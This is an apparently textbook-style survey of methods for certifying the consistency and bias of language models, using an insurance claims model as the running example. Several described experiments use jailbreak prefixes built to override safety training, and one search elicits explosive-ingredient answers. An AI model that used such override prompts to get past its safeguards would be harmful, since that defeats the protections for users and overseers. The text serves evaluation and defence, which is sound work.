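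## Computing guaranteed bounds for two prompts and comparing them

Provers that track ranges through every layer can't handle large language models, but a single prompt needs no ranges because the network computes the next-token probabilities for any given text directly. The main difficulty is therefore the number of possible responses. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that the response to one prompt has a given property. Its program examines the most probable responses first and adds up the probability of everything it hasn't examined. Running it once on Anna Novak's claim and once on the same claim under another name gives two intervals to compare.

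### How BEAVER works

The program needs a prompt, access to the model's next-token probabilities, and an oracle that accepts or rejects each finished response. For the claims model, the oracle could accept every response whose verdict is "covered". P is the total probability of the accepted responses.

BEAVER builds a tree of tokens. The root is the empty response, which has probability 1. Every other node is the beginning of a response, called a prefix, and its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The leaves of the tree form the frontier. A leaf is either a finished response that the oracle has accepted, a finished response that it has rejected, or unresolved. The bounds are

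L = total probability of the accepted responses

U = L + total probability of the unresolved leaves

At each step, BEAVER takes the most probable unresolved leaf. If the leaf is a finished response, the oracle checks it. If it is unfinished, BEAVER runs the network once (one forward pass) and adds a child for each possible next token. BEAVER stops when no unresolved leaf has a probability above a tolerance ε, or when it has used its budget of forward passes.

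Take a toy model whose vocabulary consists of "covered", "excluded", "probably" and an end marker, and let ε be 0.03:

| Forward pass | Prefix expanded | New leaves | Oracle's decision | L | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | covered 0.91, excluded 0.06, probably 0.03 | none yet | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | covered | covered + end 0.90, covered probably 0.01 | accepts "covered" | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | excluded | excluded + end 0.04, excluded probably 0.02 | rejects "excluded" | 0.90 | 0.96 |

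The most probable unresolved leaf is now "probably", with probability 0.03, so the program stops. P lies between 0.90 and 0.96. The gap of 0.06 is the total probability of three prefixes that could still lead to either verdict.

Suresh and colleagues prove that these bounds are sound after every step. Each finished response is either a leaf or a continuation of exactly one unfinished leaf. If generation always ends, the probabilities of all continuations of a leaf sum to that leaf's probability. Each check by the oracle raises L or lowers U, so the interval never widens. If responses have a maximum length and ε is 0, the program eventually finds P exactly.

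They also prove that no other order of expansion reaches the tolerance with fewer forward passes, among verifiers that start from an empty tree and expand one prefix per pass. Every such verifier must expand all unfinished prefixes with probability above ε. A prefix is at least as probable as any of its continuations, so BEAVER expands exactly these prefixes, of which there are three in the example. The theorem concerns only the largest unresolved leaf, so the gap between L and U can still be wide if thousands of tiny leaves remain.

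Current models often have vocabularies of more than 100,000 tokens, so BEAVER keeps at most 500 children per prefix and 10,000 unresolved leaves. It adds the discarded probability to U, which keeps the bounds sound.

### Experiments with five models

Suresh and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, including Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.3-70B. For each of three tasks, they drew 300 combinations of requests from safety benchmarks and system prompts designed to override the model's safety training.

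- Privacy: the response must not contain any of 3,294 email addresses from the published Enron archive.
- Code security: the completion of a C or C++ program must not match a list of insecure patterns.
- Toxicity: an automatic classifier must not rate any prefix of the response as toxic.

Responses could have up to 16 tokens in the privacy task and 32 in the others. A prompt counted as risky if U was below 0.9, which proves that the model breaks the rule more than 10% of the time. It counted as safe if L was above 0.9.

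The baseline verifier samples complete responses at random and adds the exact probability of each new one to the accepted or rejected total. Its bounds are also sound.

| Task | Certified risky by BEAVER, of 1,500 | Certified risky by sampling verifier | BEAVER's forward passes per prompt | Sampling verifier's passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 768 | 769 | 19 | 13 times as many |
| Code security | 592 | 485 | 1,139 | 1.5 times as many |
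| Toxicity | 969 | about 130 | 538 | 4.4 times as many |

The gain is largest for toxicity, where BEAVER certified prompts as risky 7.6 times as often as the baseline did. Toxic responses come in many wordings, and each sampled response accounts for only its own small probability. BEAVER can reject a prefix as soon as the classifier rates it toxic, which accounts for all its continuations at once. The baseline can't do this, so the factor of 7.6 isn't due to the search order alone.

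An evaluator who accepts a statistical certificate can do much less work in such clear cases. If ten random responses to a prompt are all toxic, then with 95% confidence, at most 26% of the model's responses to that prompt are non-toxic. BEAVER's bounds hold with certainty instead of 95% confidence.

Many prompts remained undecided, including 40 to 54% of those in the code task, depending on the model. For Qwen3-4B, the average gap between L and U was 0.25. Reducing the tolerance tenfold took about five times as many forward passes and narrowed the gap only to 0.15.

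### A bound from below only

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the same kind of tree for harmful responses. They first take 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses and compute the average difference between the network's internal vectors for the two groups, which gives a harmful direction. In the search, they prioritize probable prefixes whose internal vectors point in that direction. When the search finds a harmful prefix, it adds the prefix's probability to the bound and explores that branch no further. The oracle must therefore treat a harmful prefix as harmful whatever follows. A misleading direction makes the search less productive, but the bound remains true because it includes only harmful text that the search has found.

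In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and an oracle checked the responses for three chemical names. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, random sampling found no harmful response, which showed only that the probability of one was below about 5%, with 95% confidence. The guided search proved that this probability was at least 4 · 10⁻⁷. For a similar request to Phi-4, the lower bound was 2 · 10⁻¹⁴. Such small bounds prove that harmful responses are possible, and the search provides examples, but the bounds barely narrow down how often these responses occur.

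Suresh and colleagues reimplemented this method and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task, with the same budget for each prompt. In the code task, it certified 12 and 13 prompts as risky for the two models tested, while BEAVER certified 19 and 18. In the toxicity task, it certified 6 and 20, while BEAVER certified 8 and 47. It can't certify any prompt as safe, because it has no upper bound on harm. The 10% threshold favours BEAVER, though, because Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much rarer events, whose prefixes BEAVER would leave unexpanded.

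Lower bounds alone also can't show that a model treats two prompts alike. If the probability of harm is at least 0.01 under both prompts, it could still be 0.01 under one and 0.9 under the other.

### From two intervals to a relational guarantee

BEAVER analyzes one prompt at a time. The comparison of two prompts below is a derivation from its bounds, not a published result.

Let p and p′ be the probabilities of "covered" for the two claims, with p in [L, U] and p′ in [L′, U′]. Then

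L − U′ ≤ p − p′ ≤ U − L′

|p − p′| ≤ max(U − L′, U′ − L)

Suppose Anna Novak's claim has the interval from the toy example, [0.90, 0.96], and the same claim from Jamal Harris has [0.80, 0.85]. The probabilities then differ by at least 0.05 and at most 0.16. These bounds prove a guarantee with a tolerance of 0.2 and refute one with a tolerance of 0.03. To decide whether a guarantee with a tolerance of 0.1 holds, the insurer has to expand the trees further.

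The same intervals also bound ratios. The probability of not getting "covered" is between 0.04 and 0.10 for Anna Novak and between 0.15 and 0.20 for Jamal Harris, so his risk is between 1.5 and 5 times hers.

The bound on |p − p′| cannot be smaller than the average of the two gaps, because U − L′ and U′ − L add up to the sum of the gaps. With gaps of 0.25, as in the code task, no tolerance below 0.25 is provable, even if the model behaves identically on both prompts. In the privacy task, the average gap was between 0.004 and 0.043, depending on the model. A verdict of a few tokens is closer in length to an email address than to a piece of code, so useful comparisons seem feasible for the claims model if its answers are short.

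We can also bound the total variation distance, which covers every event at once. Let R be the set of finished responses that both trees contain, P(y) and Q(y) the probabilities of a response y under the two prompts, and r and r′ the probability that each distribution gives to responses outside R. Then

TV ≤ ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)| + ½ (r + r′)

where the sum is over R. The second term is enough because |P(y) − Q(y)| is never larger than P(y) + Q(y). In the example, let the second tree give "covered" 0.80 and "excluded" 0.15, and leave 0.05 unresolved. The distance is then at most ½ (0.10 + 0.11) + ½ (0.06 + 0.05) = 0.16. It is also at least 0.11, because the probability of the response "excluded" alone differs by that much.

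If only one tree contains a response, a program can compute the missing probability by running the network on that response under the other prompt. The program could also grow both trees together, always expanding the prefix with the largest combined probability, which would shrink r + r′ quickly.

For responses that are too varied to list, Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, use sampling. They start from the identity

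TV = average of max(0, 1 − Q(y)/P(y)) over responses y drawn from P

They compare different ways of running the same model, but the identity holds for any two distributions, including those for two prompts. The insurer would sample responses to the first claim, compute each response's probability under both claims, and average the quantity the identity gives for each response. About 740 responses are enough to estimate the distance to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, regardless of their length. This gives a statistical certificate rather than a deterministic one.

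### What limits the bounds

An insurer can use BEAVER on a model whose weights are public, and a developer can use it on its own models. Most models offered only through an online interface don't return enough of their next-token probabilities for BEAVER to work.

The weights alone also don't determine these probabilities. Price and colleagues ran the same Qwen3-0.6B weights on two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. For 500-token responses to one prompt, they estimated a total variation distance of 0.586 between the two programs' outputs, and the distance grew with response length. When Suresh and colleagues repeated a BEAVER run with unchanged settings, 3 to 6 of 300 prompts changed category. The certificate therefore applies to one serving setup, and both claims should be checked under the same conditions.

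The results also depend on the sampling settings. The main experiments used temperature 1. With temperature 0.7 and only the most probable tokens allowed, the average gap for Qwen3-4B in the code task fell from 0.25 to 0.01, and the computation needed about a quarter as many forward passes. An insurer should therefore verify the model under the settings it uses, which may also take less computation.

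Long responses are the most serious limitation, because their probability is spread over too many texts. If the most probable token always has probability 0.9, even the most probable prefix falls below 0.001 after 66 tokens. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER then can't resolve any response longer than that. The interval stays close to [0, 1] unless the oracle can decide from shorter prefixes.

This affects models that reason before they answer. Suresh and colleagues handle them by sampling a chain of reasoning and bounding only the answer that follows it. For a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, 7 of 10 toxicity prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others. If the insurer compared the two claims using one chain each, it could therefore mistake a difference between chains for an effect of the name. It would have to sample many chains for each claim.

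Each tree covers one prompt, so the insurer needs one tree per name. The largest difference between any two names is at most the highest U minus the lowest L. In the privacy task, prompts took an average of 0.4 seconds each with 32 running at once, so 1,000 names would take about seven minutes at that speed. Insurance claims are longer than those prompts and would take more time.

The result also depends on the oracle. In an earlier set of runs, Suresh and colleagues raised the toxicity classifier's threshold from 0.4 to 0.8, and the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 243 to 201 out of 318. For insurance, the oracle needs a rule for conditional responses such as "Covered, provided that the cellar was locked". If it counts this response as "covered" and the response to the other claim is simply "Covered", the comparison misses a condition imposed on only one claimant.

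### From sampled prompts to a distribution of prompts

Nobody can build a tree for every possible rewording, so Suresh and colleagues sample prompts from a distribution. They count the prompts that BEAVER certifies as risky and compute a confidence interval for the share of risky prompts in the whole distribution. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the privacy distribution are risky for each of the five models. They count undecided prompts as not risky, so the true share may be higher.

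In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) average the bounds instead of counting prompts. They ran BEAVER on 50 random prompts for each of ten specifications. For each specification, they averaged L and U separately, then lowered the average L and raised the average U by a statistical margin. Each margin is allowed a 2.5% chance of failing, so both hold with at least 95% confidence. The resulting bounds on the probability that Qwen3-4B reveals no private address averaged 0.52 and 0.76 across the ten specifications.

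*Lumos* is a language for writing specifications of this kind. One of its examples uses pairs of prompts about a male and a female engineer. A classifier compares one sampled response to each prompt, so chance differences between the responses affect the result.

Pairwise bounds would remove this source of chance. The insurer would draw random pairs of a claim and its rewording and count the pairs for which BEAVER proves that the probabilities of "covered" differ by at most 0.1. If all 300 pairs in a sample pass, the insurer can be 95% confident that at least 99% of pairs in that distribution meet the tolerance. Pairs whose intervals are too wide to decide must count as failures, which can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false.

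## Certifying consistency by sampling prompts

An insurer that can only send text to a model and read its answers can still obtain a statistical certificate. It draws sets of related prompts at random and counts how often the model's responses to a set satisfy the requirement. The method works for a model of any size because it does not require access to the model's internals.

### The procedure and the numbers

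For a guarantee about names, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Fix a distribution over prompt sets. For example, pick a claim at random from last year's files, pick two names from a list, and write the claim under each name.
2. Draw n sets independently.
3. Send every prompt to the model in a separate conversation.
4. Apply an oracle to all the responses in a set together. The set is a success if the verdicts agree.
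5. From the number of successes k, compute an interval for p, the probability that a random set is a success.

Step 5 usually relies on a method that C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934. For 95% confidence, the ends of the interval are the solutions of two equations:

Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) · p_Lⁱ · (1 − p_L)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) · p_Uⁱ · (1 − p_U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025

The lower end p_L is the value of p at which k or more successes would occur with probability 2.5%, and the upper end p_U is the value at which k or fewer would. If all n sets are successes, the interval runs from 0.025^(1/n) to 1.

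| Sets drawn | Failures | 95% interval for p |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.929 to 1 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.894 to 0.9995 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.782 to 0.967 |
| 300 | 0 | 0.988 to 1 |
| 3,688 | 0 | 0.999 to 1 |

An insurer that needs only a lower bound can allow the whole 5% error on that side. Certifying that p is at least 0.999 then takes 2,995 sets with no failures, or about 4,740 with one failure. A sample of 50 sets has a 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 95% chance of missing a fault that affects one set in a thousand.

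If the model samples its answers, p also includes that randomness. For example, a model that answers "covered" with probability 0.95 regardless of the name gives matching answers for 90.5% of pairs of names, but for only 60% of sets of ten names. A certificate for pairs therefore doesn't apply to larger sets.

### LLMCert-B

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, apply this procedure to bias. Their tool, LLMCert-B, draws counterfactual prompt sets, whose prompts differ only in the demographic group they mention. The group must be irrelevant to the request, so the definition excludes questions such as how to prepare for becoming a parent. A bias detector D reads all the responses to a set and returns 0 if it finds no bias. The tool bounds

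Pr[ D(f(P₁), …, f(Pₛ)) = 0 ]

for a random set P₁, …, Pₛ. Chaudhary and colleagues call their specifications the first relational properties for trustworthy language models. Researchers had compared outputs on swapped group words before, as Garg and colleagues did for toxicity classifiers in 2018. The new part was a bound that covers a whole distribution of prompts to a model that writes free text.

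The experiments used 250 unfinished sentences about professions from the BOLD dataset, each in a male and a female version. They also used 48 stereotypes from the DecodingTrust benchmark, each in a version about black people and a version about white people. Each certificate covers one pair of prompts, with a random prefix in front of both. The prefixes were meaningless tokens, random variations of known instructions for overriding safety training, or such instructions with noise added to their embeddings. Each certificate used 50 samples and took one or two minutes. The table shows results for BOLD, with bounds averaged over the 250 certificates.

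| Model | Unbiased, no prefix | Certified bounds, meaningless prefixes | Unbiased, one fixed adversarial prefix | Certified bounds, varied adversarial prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 0.92–1.0 | 41.0% | 0.22–0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 0.92–1.0 | 50.2% | 0.44–0.67 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 0.92–1.0 | 74.1% | 0.60–0.83 |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 0.92–1.0 | 99.9% | 0.80–0.96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 0.93–1.0 | 99.8% | 0.92–1.0 |

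An ordinary benchmark without prefixes would rate all five models as almost free of bias. Most of the gap between its scores and the last column comes from the harder prompts, not from the statistics. Drawing prefixes from a distribution can still reveal effects that a single fixed prefix misses, since GPT-4 was affected by variations of the fixed prefix even though the original had no visible effect on it.

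Even when all 50 samples are unbiased, the lower bound is only 0.93, so these certificates can't distinguish a model that is unbiased 99.9% of the time from one that is unbiased 96% of the time. Each certificate also has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so about a dozen of each model's 250 certificates could miss the true value.

Refusals count as unbiased, and several models, including Claude and the Llama models, often refused. Under the same rule, an insurer's model that gave no answer on any claim would get a perfect certificate. All the models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures illustrate the method rather than how current models behave.

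### When the oracle makes mistakes

The bias detector for BOLD is an older classifier that scores how favourably a text describes a person. To check it, Chaudhary and colleagues had three people label each of 490 pairs of responses and took the majority label. The detector's output matched that label for 76% of the pairs. People confirmed the bias in 93% of the pairs it flagged, but it flagged only 50% of the pairs they considered biased.

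These three figures imply that people saw bias in about 45% of the pairs, while the detector flagged it in only 24%. The rate of unbiased responses in this sample was therefore about 55% by human judgment and 76% by the detector's. Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that their certified bounds are too favourable to the models. They also think that some of the detector's supposed false alarms were real bias that the annotators missed.

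Let r be the true share of sets that violate the requirement, s the share of violations that the oracle flags, and a the share of acceptable sets that it flags by mistake. The oracle then flags a share

q = r · s + (1 − r) · a

of all sets. For the BOLD detector, s is 0.50 and a is about 0.03. If 20% of the sets are biased, it flags only 12.4%. If 1% are biased, it flags 3.5%, because false alarms then outnumber the violations it finds. The two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of 5.7%.

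If such an oracle flags none of 50 sets, q is at most 7.1%. Since q is at least r · s, the true rate r can be as high as 14.2%, so the certified interval should start at 0.86 instead of 0.93.

If people label a random subsample, the insurer can estimate s and a and solve the equation for r:

r = (q − a) / (s − a)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen proposed this correction for medical tests in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that judge other models' responses, and give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about s and a. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn it into a test for certification. To certify that r is below a limit r\*, they first compute the share that the judge would flag exactly at the limit, q\* = a + (s − a) · r\*. The model passes, with 95% confidence,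 if the judge flags less than

q\* − 1.645 · √( q\*(1 − q\*)/n + r\*² · s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − r\*)² · a(1 − a)/m₀ )

Here n is the number of sets that only the judge has assessed, m₁ the number of sets in which people found a violation, and m₀ the number in which they found none.

Suppose adjusters label 1,000 pairs of responses and find 25 inconsistent pairs. The judge flags 22 of the inconsistent pairs and 39 of the other 975, so s = 0.88 and a = 0.04. For a limit of 5%, q\* is 8.2%, and the margin lowers the threshold to 7.0%. If the judge flags 6.1% of another 10,000 pairs, the model passes. With the same data, the model would pass for any limit down to about 3.9%.

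But the adjusters' 1,000 labels alone are enough to show that the rate is below 3.5%, so adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts has made the limit worse. The judge's false alarms are more frequent than the violations, and their rate is more uncertain than the violation rate estimated from the human labels alone. If the judge had raised only one false alarm among the 975 pairs, the limit would have fallen to about 3.0%. Feng and colleagues derive the general condition under which a judge improves on human labels alone. An insurer is well placed to meet this condition, because a fixed answer format lets a simple program extract the verdicts almost without error.

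Very small labelled samples can make the correction useless. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one dataset had only three labelled items usable for estimating false alarms, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

Reusing old labels for a new model saves work but can mislead badly. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured how well the judge Mistral Large separates right from wrong answers to biology questions, using the difference s − a, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. It was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. The correction divides by s − a, so it magnifies any error in that difference. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, sharing one model's labels gave a confident result in the wrong direction. The insurer should therefore label fresh responses from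 each model it certifies.

### Writing the specification as a program

A certificate is only as clear as the description of its prompt distribution, which researchers often bury in a long script. In Lumos, the language mentioned in the previous section for combining bounds across prompts, this description is a short program. The program samples from a graph whose nodes hold text and whose edges hold relations between nodes. In a medical graph, for example, it can pick a drug, follow an edge marked "treat" to a disease, and insert both names into a question.

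For the claims model, let each node in the set N stand for one event, such as the theft from Anna Novak's cellar, and store several wordings of the claim. This program follows the syntax of Lumos:

```
G := Graph(N, ∅)
estimateProb 0.05 3688 "Clopper-Pearson":
c := sample(meas(N))
prompt1 := policy + format("{c}", G)
prompt2 := policy + format("{c}", G)
toEstimate(J({L(prompt1), L(prompt2)}) = 1)
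```

The second line specifies a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from 3,688 runs of the lines below it. Each run picks an event using probabilities set by the function `meas`. The command `format` replaces `{c}` with a randomly chosen wording of that event, so the two prompts usually contain different wordings. L is the claims model, and J is an oracle that returns 1 if the verdicts agree. If all the runs succeed, the program certifies that p is at least 0.999.

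These lines show that the certificate covers only events in N and wordings stored there, and that the policy documents never change. They also allow a run to compare a wording with itself, which makes the model look slightly more consistent than it is. If each event has 20 equally likely wordings, this happens in one run in 20.

The language runs the program from scratch for every sample, but it can't control external tools. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore require that models, judges and other tools keep no memory between runs and don't change during certification. A judge that retains earlier verdicts, or a server that returns stored responses, would make the samples dependent. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write programs from plain descriptions. After up to three rewrites of the descriptions, it produced correct programs for all six test specifications. These programs had about half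 as many lines as the equivalent Python scripts.

### Comparing a name change with harmless rewording

Suppose changing the claimant's name changes the verdict for 5% of claims. The model may be treating names differently, or it may be so unstable that any small edit would change about as many verdicts. *Compared to What?* examines this problem with 919 patient descriptions from medical exam questions. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases when the patient's gender changed and in 14.1% when a program paraphrased one sentence instead, a difference of about seven patients.

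The paraphrase has to be about as large an edit as the name change. When Llama-3.1-8B was asked whether patients needed a clinic visit, paraphrases that altered 5% of the tokens changed 5% of the answers, and paraphrases that altered 60% of the tokens changed 13% of the answers. A new name alters only a few tokens, so comparing it with a heavily reworded claim would hide a real effect.

The researchers repeated an earlier study of 100 patient descriptions that had found models sensitive to gender and writing style, this time using paraphrases of matching size as a baseline. Only 5 of 120 statistical tests showed an effect beyond that baseline. All five concerned expressive language and the smaller of two Llama models, and none concerned gender. Repeating the same prompt was not a sufficient baseline. The edit had a larger effect than random variation between runs in 14 of 24 comparisons,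 but in 12 of those 14 its effect was not demonstrably larger than that of a paraphrase.

These results don't prove that gender has no effect, because 100 descriptions is a small sample and a faulty paraphrase can raise the baseline by changing the correct answer. With 4,472 biographies, the same approach found bias in Qwen3-32B. Changing a biography to describe a woman made the model favour "nurse" over "professor" slightly more, but changed its answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did.

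An insurer can use a paired design, in which every claim serves as its own control. It sends the original claim, the claim under another name, and a paraphrase that changes equally many words. Suppose 1,000 claims give these counts:

| | Paraphrase keeps the verdict | Paraphrase changes the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **New name keeps the verdict** | 923 | 22 |
| **New name changes the verdict** | 40 | 15 |

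The new name changes 5.5% of verdicts and the paraphrase 3.7%. Only the 62 claims on which exactly one of the edits changes the verdict help to compare them. The name changes the verdict on 40 of these and the paraphrase on 22. If names mattered no more than wording, either edit would be equally likely to be the one that changes the verdict, and the name would account for 40 or more of the 62 with a probability of about 1.5%. This is fairly good evidence that the name has an effect of its own.

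If the insurer has promised the same verdict under every name, 55 of the 1,000 claims violate that promise, whether the cause is prejudice or general instability. The baseline helps the insurer explain the changes and choose a remedy, because a generally unstable model needs a different repair from one that responds to names. The insurer should also count how many changes go against each group, since random instability should harm both about equally.

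### How a certificate can mislead

The Clopper-Pearson formula assumes independent samples. Suppose an insurer takes ten claims, rewords each 300 times and finds no failures. If it counts these as 3,000 independent successes, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.999 on the success rate. But if the model fails only on one type of claim, which makes up 5% of all claims, ten random claims include none of that type with probability 60%. The insurer can avoid the problem by using each claim only once. If it needs several wordings per claim, it has to account for the grouping. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to compare pairs of items from different reviewers of the same scientific paper. It computed the uncertainty by resampling whole papers instead of single pairs.

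A certificate also doesn't cover prompts from another distribution. In Chaudhary and colleagues' tests of models for self-driving cars, Qwen2-VL was shown images of a clear road and asked whether a right turn was possible. The certified probability of a correct answer was between 0.78 and 0.88 in good weather, and between 0.03 and 0.10 in heavy rain. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) examined rules that let a model answer on its own only if it reports enough confidence. When rules meant to keep errors below 20% on school science questions were applied to TruthfulQA, the error rate exceeded that limit by up to 30.6 percentage points. Similarly, if the claims model is certified on last year's files, the certificate may not hold for next year's claims.

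Trying many versions and reporting the best one invalidates the stated confidence. Suppose an insurer tests 20 system prompts on 300 new pairs each, and every prompt has a failure rate of exactly 1%. Each prompt has only a 4.9% chance of passing without a failure, but there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 20 will. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) therefore divides the permitted error among the candidates. With 20 candidates, each gets 0.25% instead of 5%, and certifying a failure rate below 1% takes 597 successes without a failure instead of 299. The candidates must also be fixed before anyone looks at the certification data. Repairing the failures and testing again on the same pairs proves little.

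Stopping the sampling as soon as the result looks good causes a similar error. Sequential tests avoid it, as do the methods in *CITE* (2026), which stay valid no matter when sampling stops.

The provider may also change the model after certification. The guarantee in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) holds only while the weights, the sampling method, the system prompt and the prompt distribution stay the same, and it must be recomputed if any of them changes. Users often can't tell when this happens. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model in a provider's compliance documents may not be the one its customers receive.

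Customers can detect some changes. If the interface returns token probabilities, the method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) can detect even a single step of further training. *API-TAIL* (2026) needs only the text of the responses to detect providers that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model. When a tenth of the responses came from a substitute, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and it falsely flagged honest providers at most 6.9% of the time. An insurer that relies on such a test would still miss some substitutions, so it should also repeat the certification regularly.

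The certified probability is an average over the distribution, so it does not limit the worst case. Chaudhary and colleagues state that their specifications describe average behaviour, because they draw the prefixes at random instead of searching for the most harmful ones. A model with a certificate of 0.999 can still fail on every claim from people with one particular name, if that name appears in fewer than one in a thousand sets. It can also accept every false claim that uses a particular wording, and a claimant who finds that wording can use it every time. The insurer can limit how often the model fails particular groups by certifying each group separately, but each certificate needs its own 2,995 successes.

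### Are these the strongest guarantees available?

Chaudhary and colleagues argue in the Lumos paper that statistical certificates from outside the model are the strongest guarantees attainable for deployed systems. They write that methods for analyzing the weights don't scale to large models, and that companies don't publish the weights of their leading models. Some failures are inevitable among so many possible prompts, so a guarantee has to be about how often they happen. Other work has applied the same kind of certificate to conversations, and *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) applies it to an agent's choice of tools.

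The argument holds for many closed systems, but not for all deployed systems. If the insurer can see the token probabilities, BEAVER can give bounds that hold with certainty for single prompts. With the same access, Nazeri and colleagues' tree search can prove that harmful responses are possible even when sampling finds none.

Even without such access, the insurer can sometimes be certain. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, the insurer can test every name on a short list. Alternatively, it can remove the name field from the input.

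If none of this applies and the insurer can only draw random prompts, no method can improve much on these numbers. Suppose a rule certifies a consistency of at least 0.999 after n successes and no failures. A model just below 0.999 passes with probability almost 0.999ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 2,995. Without further assumptions about the model, any rule that accepts fewer samples would certify some inadequate models more than 5% of the time.

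## Certifying the worst variant by randomizing the input

A claimant can keep rewording a claim until one version succeeds, and a certificate based on random rewordings doesn't rule this out. Randomized smoothing does, for every version within a stated number of word changes. It also needs only the ability to send texts to a model and read the answers. The insurer processes each claim in three steps:

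1. Make many copies of the claim and replace randomly chosen words in each with a placeholder.
2. Send every copy to the original model, called the base model.
3. Return the answer that most of the copies get.

Together these steps form a new model, the smoothed model, and the guarantee applies only to it. The base model may still change its answer when a single word changes, so the insurer has to use the smoothed model for real claims.

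### The masking certificate

In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) developed the method for images by hiding random pixels. In *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) adapted it to text and called it RanMASK.

Suppose a claim has h words, each copy keeps k of them, and a claimant changes d words. Apply the same random mask to the original and the changed version. If the mask hides all d changed words, the two copies are identical, so the base model treats them identically. There are C(h, k) ways to choose k words out of h, and C(h − d, k) of them avoid the changed words. At least one changed word therefore stays visible with probability

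Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

Only the copies with a visible change can get a different answer. If a share p of the original's copies get "covered", at least p − Δ of the changed version's copies do too. The smoothed model's answer is certified for d changes if

p − Δ > ½

This holds for any d words and any replacements, so it covers the worst variant.

Take a claim of 20 words: "Thieves broke into Anna Novak's locked cellar on 3 March and took her bicycle. The police came the next morning." Let each copy keep four words, and let p be 0.9.

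| Changed words | Probability that the mask hides them all | Δ | p − Δ | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.70 | yes |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.53 | yes |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.39 | no |

All versions with up to two changes get "covered", so any two of them agree. But changing the name to Jamal Harris changes three words, because "her" also becomes "his". If each copy kept only two words, Δ for three changes would fall to 0.28. That would be enough if p stayed at 0.9, but the base model would have to classify each copy from just those two words.

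In practice, the insurer estimates p from a sample of masks and uses the lower end of a confidence interval. If 920 of 1,000 copies get "covered", the lower end is about 0.90 at 95% confidence. The smoothed model also votes over a limited number of copies when it answers real claims. With two changed words, the true share of "covered" could be as low as 0.53. A vote of 1,000 copies would then be wrong about 2% of the time, and a vote of 100 copies about a quarter of the time.

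### What masking costs

The certificate requires heavy masking, which removes information the base model needs. Zeng and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on masked texts and tested it on sorting news articles by topic (AG News) and judging whether film reviews are positive (SST-2). The certified radius of a text is the largest number of word changes that its certificate covers.

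| Words masked | AG News: accuracy | AG News: reported median radius | SST-2: accuracy | SST-2: reported median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 84.3% | 1 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | none |

Many words in a news article point to its topic, but the sentiment of a review can depend on one word. With 90% of the words masked, accuracy on reviews was no better than guessing.

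The reported radii appear to be one too high. At 40% masking, a single changed word stays visible in about 60% of the copies, so no text can be certified for even one change. The published procedure increases the number of changes until its test fails and then returns the number at which it failed, which would explain the discrepancy. The main result for news would then be four words instead of five.

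Zeng and colleagues also replace Δ with βΔ, where β is the probability that a masked copy of the original text gets the original answer, given that the mask leaves at least one changed position visible. β depends on which words change, so a sound certificate would need its largest possible value. They use p instead, because β was close to p on average for randomly chosen words. In the example with 20 words, suppose p is 0.8 and two words change. The shortcut gives 0.8 − 0.8 · 0.37 ≈ 0.505 and certifies the answer, but the sound bound is only 0.43, so an attacker who chooses the right two words might succeed.

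A more basic problem for insurance is that the certificate covers every replacement, including "locked" with "open". The calculation for one changed word shows that at least 70% of the copies of the open-cellar claim are classified as "covered", so the smoothed model accepts the claim. If the policy covers theft only from locked rooms, the certificate proves that the model gets this claim wrong. Masking therefore suits tasks in which no single word decides the answer.

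### Replacing words with synonyms

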